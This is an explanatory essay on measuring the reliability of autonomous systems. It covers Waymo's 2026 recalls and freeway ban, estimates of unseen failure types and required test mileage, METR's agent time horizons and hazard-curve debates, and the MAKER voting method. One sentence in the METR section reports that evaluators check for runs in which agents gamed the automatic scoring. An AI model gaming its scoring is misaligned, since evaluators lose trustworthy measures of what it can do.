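Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. The company made another update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 9, three cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. The next day, another car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic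 with a rolling roadblock.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into active construction zones. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service, and it stays in place until the company corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets.

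On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed lanes and the other after a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily obstructed the officer. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on November 6 and was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. Press counts of the recalled vehicles differ. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents, gives 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record, an incident register, notes a report of 3,871, which matches the June recall and probably comes from it.

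| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped | Software, November 5–17, 2025 | Further incidents, and a federal review of the fix |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Work on a permanent remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones, 13 times in the filing's chronology | Software and operating changes, from June 16 | Eleven more entries into closed lanes |
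| November 2026, closed lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | No freeway driving | Work on a software remedy |
| November 2026, hand signals | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer | Software, completed November 6 | Too early to judge |

### Why a list of edge cases stays incomplete

Freeway lanes can be closed in different ways, so a single test for "closed lane" would not cover them all. In Phoenix, the cars missed a sign on a ramp, while in the Bay Area they drove through a gap between cones. In a rolling roadblock, police close every lane using only their moving cars. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

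Suppose testers describe a closure by answering six questions, such as how workers have marked it, whether they have finished setting it up, what the traffic alongside is doing and how well the car can see. With four possible answers to each question, there are 4^6, or 4,096, kinds of closure. Simulating 4,096 scenes is easy, and the methods for testing combinations in conventional software would need far fewer. Choosing the questions is the difficult part. In the May incidents, a second hazard on the freeway may have contributed to the failure, so questions about the closure alone could have missed a condition that mattered. Testers could add a seventh question about other hazards, but they would have had little reason to do so before the incidents.

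The school-bus failures had at least two different causes, and a tester who knew only about the first would not have looked for the second. The original fault was in how two parts of the software interacted. In January, the car stopped, detected that it needed help and received a wrong answer. In both cases a bystander would see a car pass a bus with its stop arm out, but engineers have to fix the two problems in different places.

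### How likely the next failure is to be of a new kind

Engineers can't count the kinds of failure they have never seen, but they can estimate how often they will run into one. Alan Turing devised a way of doing this during his codebreaking work in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Good-Turing estimation needs two numbers from a log of events: the total number of events, N, and the number of types that appear exactly once, N₁. Then:

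P(the next event is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a company has logged 200 surprising events on the road, and 20 of them are each the only one of their type. The next surprising event then has roughly a 10% chance (20/200) of being a type that isn't in the log.

To see why, we can remove one event from the log and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type is new if none of the other 199 events share it, which means that type appeared only once in the full log. Repeating this for every event gives 20 new ones out of 200. The types seen once can therefore be used to estimate how often new types will arrive, without guessing how many unseen types exist.

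The estimate assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. New software violates the second assumption. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but no log from those miles could have contained the school-bus fault introduced in the August release. New cities and new kinds of road have a similar effect.

The answer also depends on how people group the events. The 13 incidents in the June filing fall into two types, missed ramp signs (six) and gaps between cones (seven). Neither type appears just once, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero. But the 13 incidents happened on only three days, and cars running the same software may fail together when they pass the same closure. If each day counts as one event, the log has two events of the first type and one of the second, and the estimate becomes one in three. With so few events, neither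 estimate is very reliable, but the large difference between them is a good reason for operators to publish how they group incidents.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Good-Turing estimation also provides the count needed for Koopman's comparison of 100 and 100,000 kinds of surprise. After the comparison's billion miles of testing, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is close to zero with 100 kinds and about 99% with 100,000. If engineers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, the same share of the original surprises will keep happening.

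It is possible to work out how long they would have to continue. If every kind of surprise occurs at the same rate λ per mile, and engineers fix each kind the first time they see it, the rate of surprises after T miles is:

rate after T miles = starting rate × e^(−λT)

The rate halves when T = 0.693/λ. With 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, halving the rate takes about 69 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covered in about eight months at its October 2025 pace. With 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, halving it takes 69 billion miles, or about 660 years at the same pace.

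In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that if surprises have a heavy enough tail, a company can't reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it. The car also has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar and do something safe, even if nobody has worked out what the situation is. Part of Waymo's June remedy follows this approach, because the car slows down when it may be in a construction zone, before it is certain. Such a fallback can also fail, as the Austin bus case shows.

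The calculation is probably too pessimistic about learned models in treating every kind of surprise as separate. Training on one odd arrangement of cones should help with many others, and a fix that covers a thousand related kinds makes the tail much shorter. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that each fix works the first time and breaks nothing else. Waymo's record is evidence against this, since seven cars entered closed lanes after the April changes, eight after the June software and three after the November update.

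### 275 million miles without a death

A company could drive enough miles to measure deaths, the outcome people care about most, instead of listing failures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate. They used the 2013 rate, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

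Putting the human death rate into the rule of three gives the answer:

(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle for flight-control software, which has a far stricter requirement.

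Large fleets can now reach the first of these distances. Waymo put its total at nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and at even two million miles a week it would have passed 275 million by about November. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The US death rate counts deaths regardless of who was to blame, so a comparison with it has to include the death in that crash. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

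The miles would also have to come from the same system. Waymo has changed its software many times since it began driving without people at the wheel, and a mile driven by one release is only indirect evidence about the next. If a company restarted the count at every release, it would replace each release before reaching the required mileage. Keeping a single count across releases means assuming that no update makes the cars more dangerous, but the August 2025 update made them more dangerous around school buses.

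It takes much less driving to measure the risk of less severe outcomes, because they happen more often. In Kalra and Paddock's data, the US rate was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers on injuries. Waymo therefore has substantial evidence about injuries but much less about deaths.

### A power cut that reached many cars at once

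On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

In Waymo's own account, published three days after the outage, its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, as drivers should, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* instead describes the cars as not knowing how to operate without traffic signals. If Waymo's account is right, each car could handle the rare input, and the service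 failed because so many cars encountered it at about the same time.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 20 questions a minute. On a normal day each car sends a question every 200 minutes, so four arrive per minute and hardly any car waits. During a power cut each moving car sends questions ten times as often, so at first 40 arrive per minute. The queue grows until 400 cars, half the fleet, are standing still. The other 400 then send 20 questions a minute, which the staff can just keep up with, and each car waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

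Testing one car at one dark intersection, even thousands of times, would not have revealed this problem. The average rate of requests for confirmation over a year would not have revealed it either, because one bad day barely changes that average. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests. That should shorten the queue during a power cut, but a flood, an earthquake or a mobile network failure could also affect many cars at once.

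Something similar happens on a smaller scale when several cars pass the same closure. Of the 24 closed-lane incidents in the June and November recalls, at least 15 took place on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Human drivers also follow one another into mistakes, but cars running the same software share one set of weights, so they are likely to misread the same cones in the same way until somebody intervenes.

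### Generated scenes

Waymo can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. In February 2026 it presented the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates driving scenes, including what the car's cameras and laser sensor would record. Engineers can describe a scene in words or change one from a real drive. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded residential street.

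Simulation partly solves the problem of testing for rare events. A simulator can take a situation that occurs once per 100 million miles and produce it 10,000 times in an afternoon with different light, traffic and road layouts, and engineers can run every new release through all of these versions. Waymo could, for example, recreate the seven entries of May 18 and vary the spacing of the cones. Engineers can also have a program search the simulator for failures instead of choosing the scenes themselves.

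If the software fails in 3% of 10,000 simulated closures, engineers can't convert that into failures per mile without knowing how often real closures resemble the simulated ones. They also have to decide which scenes to generate and what the car should do in each. Two months after Waymo included a flooded street among its examples of simulated scenes, one of its cars drove into water on a 40 mph road. The incident shows that being able to simulate one kind of flood doesn't guarantee the right response to another. It doesn't show that simulation failed, because Waymo hasn't published the tests its software had passed by then.

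### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to a September 2026 figure that Rivers reports. In late 2025, the company's figures were 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury. If these figures are roughly right, replacing human drivers with these cars on the same roads would prevent many injuries, including to pedestrians and cyclists.

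Kusano and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper on 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared the rate per mile of crashes that Waymo has to report to the federal government with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, taken from police records. Since some crashes are never reported to the police, they adjusted the human rate for missing injury crashes. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who caused them, which avoids arguments about blame and probably works against Waymo, since other drivers run into its cars.

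Critics point out that most of these researchers work for Waymo. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo can also choose where its cars drive, and keeping them off roads that may flood, or off freeways altogether, may improve its average without making the software any better at handling water or cones. These are reasons to expect a smaller advantage over a careful driver in a modern car, but they seem unlikely to account for a difference as large as 90%.

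The recalls are compatible with the crash record. Neither the school-bus behaviour in the December 2025 recall nor the 11 closed-lane entries in the November recall led to a collision, so none of these incidents appears in the comparison with human drivers. The incidents were also rare. NHTSA's October 2025 figures work out to about 1,000 miles per car per week. If 4,488 cars still averaged that a year later, they drove about 24 million miles between October 1 and November 6 and entered a closed freeway lane about once every 3 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 230 years to drive 3 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because the cars do much of their driving on city streets.

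Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and the robotaxis have one, or 95% fewer. At one entry per 3 million miles, the robotaxis would enter a closed lane about 33 times over the same distance. If one entry in a hundred caused a serious crash, their total would rise from 1 to 1.3, still 93% fewer than the human figure. If one entry in ten did, the total would be 4.3, or 78% fewer. The fleet would look much safer than human drivers in every case.

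Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. If the 11 harmless entries were independent, they would be compatible with a collision chance of up to 24% per entry, because 0.76^11 is about 5%. Three of the entries happened on the same day, so the evidence is even weaker.

The extra danger would also fall mostly on road workers, who stand behind cones because they expect the lane to be empty. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that lower average risk doesn't by itself make such a car safe, partly because the average can hide a new risk to one group. The cars still prevent injuries elsewhere, but this argument explains why California could reasonably close its freeways to a fleet with a good crash record. To measure the risk to road workers, investigators would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly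 and how many they entered. Waymo's June filing gives only the entries.

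## How an agent's success rate falls with the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. Software work has no natural unit like the miles used to calculate a robotaxi's failure rate, and an agent's own steps are a poor substitute because one agent may issue a single long command where another issues twenty short ones. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

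### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and staff look for runs in which it gamed the automatic scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time and finds the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

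A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that a new hire could finish in two hours, because the people METR pays are new to each project. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

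By this measure, agents have improved quickly. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

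METR published new results on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was seven months.

The longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The suite had few very long tasks, many of them with guessed human times, and the agent solved so many tasks that too few remained to show where its success rate falls to half. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring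 these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Most of the evidence for rapid growth comes from tasks whose results a program can check, and success on those may not carry over to work that calls for judgement.

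The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite in January, the new horizons generally lay within the old confidence intervals. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the times people took on the tasks were treated, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

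### A chain of subtasks

An agent that can do an eight-hour task may still fail at a sixteen-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. Suppose that a task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agent has the same independent chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, it then has only a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one.

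This is the formula for independent steps, with human minutes as the steps. The chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it stays constant, success declines exponentially with the length t of the task, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is a half-life like that of a radioactive element:

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

If success rates follow an exponential curve, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He found that the exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

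Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents fail on long tasks because they seldom recover from a failed subtask. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but warned that the human figures combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

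### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and k sets how the hazard changes with length. The hazard is constant when k = 1, which gives Ord's exponential curve. It rises when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. For example, when k = 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is about 40% of the hazard at one hour.

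In Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every AI model. This result changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve can always fit the data at least as well as the exponential curve, which is a special case of it. He puts the typical value of k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

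Newer models had much larger values of λ and about the same k, so agents could do longer tasks but the shape of the decline stayed about the same. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. However, its fitted k was similar to that of other models. He called this puzzling and thought it might be due to noise in the data for a single model.

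### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so the horizons at higher success rates matter more in practice. Under a Weibull curve, the length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is:

T_q = T₅₀ × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves give very different results:

| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard (k = 1) | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
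|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes, which is ten hours multiplied by ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about 0.0145. With k = 0.6, that ratio is raised to the power 1/0.6, which makes it about 0.00086 and the 99% horizon 31 seconds. A lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon. On a 40-hour task, this agent would have a 20% chance of success with k = 0.6, against 6% with a constant hazard.

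The bottom of the table is hard to believe if taken literally. With the human value of k, 0.37, a person with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, yet people routinely do much longer tasks with almost no failures. METR's participants sometimes failed short tasks for reasons that may have had little to do with length, such as misreading an instruction, and a curve fitted to those failures predicts failures on even shorter tasks. The same may be true of agents. The 31-second figure therefore shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of curve, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement.

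METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which looks like an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls. This curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. The two curves are nearly the same where most of the data are. With a ten-hour 50% horizon and β = 0.8, the log-logistic gives a 78% chance of success at two hours, and the Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 77%. But on one-minute tasks, the Weibull gives a failure rate of 1.5% and the log-logistic 0.6%. Over 200 such tasks, the Weibull predicts about three failures and the log-logistic about one, too small a difference to choose between the curves.

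In this example, the log-logistic 99% horizon is nearly two minutes, about four times the Weibull's 31 seconds. The ratio depends on the fitted slopes, and Ord reports a ratio of 20 for METR's data. In this example, that ratio would give a log-logistic horizon of about ten minutes, slightly longer than the constant-hazard horizon. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

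METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short and therefore harder to design and time. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 independent tasks without a failure to show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time at one length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks, which ranged in length up to about 30 hours. Even if those tasks were all the same length and an agent solved every one, there would be too few of them, and running each task six times doesn't make up for the missing tasks.

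Faulty tasks would become a serious problem too. If the scoring programs for two tasks in a hundred reject correct answers, a perfect agent scores 98% and has no 99% horizon. The same two tasks would hardly affect its 50% horizon.

### Why the hazard may not fall during a run

Hamilton's curves compare short tasks with long ones and don't track an agent's progress through a single long task. The hazard can fall from short tasks to long ones without falling as an agent works. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for their length, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but the hazard inferred from success rates across all tasks still falls as tasks get longer.

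| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 hours | almost 0% | 25% | 13% |

The overall success rate is 72% at one hour and 25% at ten hours, whereas a constant hazard that matched the one-hour figure would give less than 4% at ten hours. The overall rate falls more slowly because the hard tasks contribute most of the failures at short lengths, and by ten hours nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks. Fitting one curve to the last column would therefore make the hazard appear to fall with length. Ord described this effect in his first essay, before he changed his mind.

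In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so that METR's type of curve would predict if runs were independent.

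Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculates how much such differences can obscure the hazard within each task. The analysis assumes that every task's hazard has the same shape, multiplied by the task's own difficulty. If a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task could be 0.6 or any higher value, including 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising one). In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fit across tasks gave a k of 0.53, lower than the value Ord found persuasive. Hamilton's result therefore doesn't rule out Ord's original model for individual tasks, or agents that become more likely to fail as they go on.

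Human time is also only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually, and that they need to look up fewer things. If a task that takes a person ten times as long requires only four times as many steps from the agent, the number of steps grows roughly as t^0.6. An agent that is equally likely to fail at every step would then have a Weibull success curve with k = 0.6.

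Nguyen and Fithian's main finding is that difficulty rises unevenly with human time. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. No single value of k can describe a curve that flattens and then steepens again. They add that the relation could be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the data.

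Researchers can learn something about the hazard within a task from how often repeated runs agree. Zhao describes an anonymous paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences in difficulty and found values of k above 1, which would mean that the hazard rises. Both that result and Hamilton's apply to a single run only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

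Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models, using generated problems in which a program could check every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer problems also had longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for the largest part of the effect, about half of it on the second model. Because the problems were artificial, the size of the effect on real software work is unknown. But the experiments show that a long task can be harder from the beginning, before the agent has made any mistakes that lead to others.

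The falling curve therefore doesn't justify checking an agent less often once it has worked for ten hours without an obvious failure. The agent may have got this far because the task is easy, which would be reassuring about the remaining hours, but it may also have made an error that nobody has noticed. METR scores a run at the end, so its data don't show when a failed run went wrong.

### Shorter horizons at work

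In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does in their own staff's work, and the horizons were far shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares the two at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, rather than results from METR's own runs.

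A second comparison in the same essay uses the strongest models available on September 1, 2026, from any company. It puts their 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the internal horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). Using the same model on both sides reduces the 133-fold gap to 33-fold, so the 33-fold figure is fairer.

Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in what the two kinds of horizon measure. A job that takes a newcomer two hours and an experienced employee 30 minutes is a two-hour task under METR's method, but a 30-minute task for a company that times its own staff. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, perhaps because a file is missing or the request is unclear. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80%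 horizon about nine times shorter when k = 0.6. Combined with a fourfold difference in timing, this would produce a gap of about 35 times.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both measurements could be right despite a 33-fold gap. The benchmark horizon is the better guide to what a model can do when the task is well specified and a program can check the result. The workplace figure is more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, because an hour an agent spends on an impossible request is still wasted. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

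Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. This is harder to explain by differences in measurement, because a fixed share of impossible tasks or a fixed difference in how people time the tasks would shorten the horizon without changing its doubling time. If the slower growth continues, it would suggest that gains on checkable tasks only partly carry over to everyday research. However, four months is a short period, and staff may have started giving better models harder work.

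The case for rapid progress doesn't depend on the exact horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's general ability from the tasks it solved, without converting the result into hours, the scores rose almost exactly in line with METR's published trend. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. If they all double every 3.6 months and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the lag will be about three years. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated a lag of about four years, assuming a constant hazard.

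## Finishing a million steps without an error

Developers who need an agent to be highly reliable on long tasks can wait for better models or build a system that catches errors at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, MAKER, which used a small language model to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a wrong move.

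### One move per agent

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

Earlier researchers had asked a single model to write out the whole solution. It usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more its success rate fell to zero. A model can fail like this even if it understands the puzzle. If it gets 99.9% of moves right, it has a 36% chance of finishing ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, and practically no chance of finishing 20. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its version of the puzzle, models received the algorithm in the prompt and still failed on long sequences, in a pattern consistent with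 small random errors building up.

MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent's prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next agent.

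At each step, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the position match. MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples another.

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of steps and projected the cost of the full run. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini was by far the cheapest for the whole task, saving thousands of dollars. They calculated that GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of three votes at each step for a 95% chance of a flawless run. A lead of three takes at least three votes, so the full run requires at least 3.1 million calls to the model.

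The run had no errors. A single success is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that finishes only one time in 20 could also have succeeded. But the number of undecided steps also fell exponentially with each round of voting after the third, as the theory predicts.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independently right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k has some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k).

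Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)^k, whatever the value of w. The wrong answer's total chance of winning is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1, because one answer eventually wins, so:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task of s steps, raising this to the power s gives the chance of a flawless run. With p = 0.99 and a million steps:

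| Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 102 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer and adds about one more call per step. A task 99 times as long would therefore need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success.

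The method depends on dividing the task into small steps. If each agent had to write 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right. MAKER would need a huge number of answers before the right one could build a lead.

### A step on which the model is often wrong

The formula assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally hard. Step 10,241 of the MAKER run took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other. The wrong answers all proposed the same illegal move, based on mistaking the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top. They contained two different versions of the resulting position, so MAKER counted them as two candidates. If all 18 votes went to the right answer and these two candidates, the right answer must have won with between 8 and 10 votes. It might well have lost if the wrong answers had all contained the same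 version.

Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. With independent errors, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole run. They found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting.

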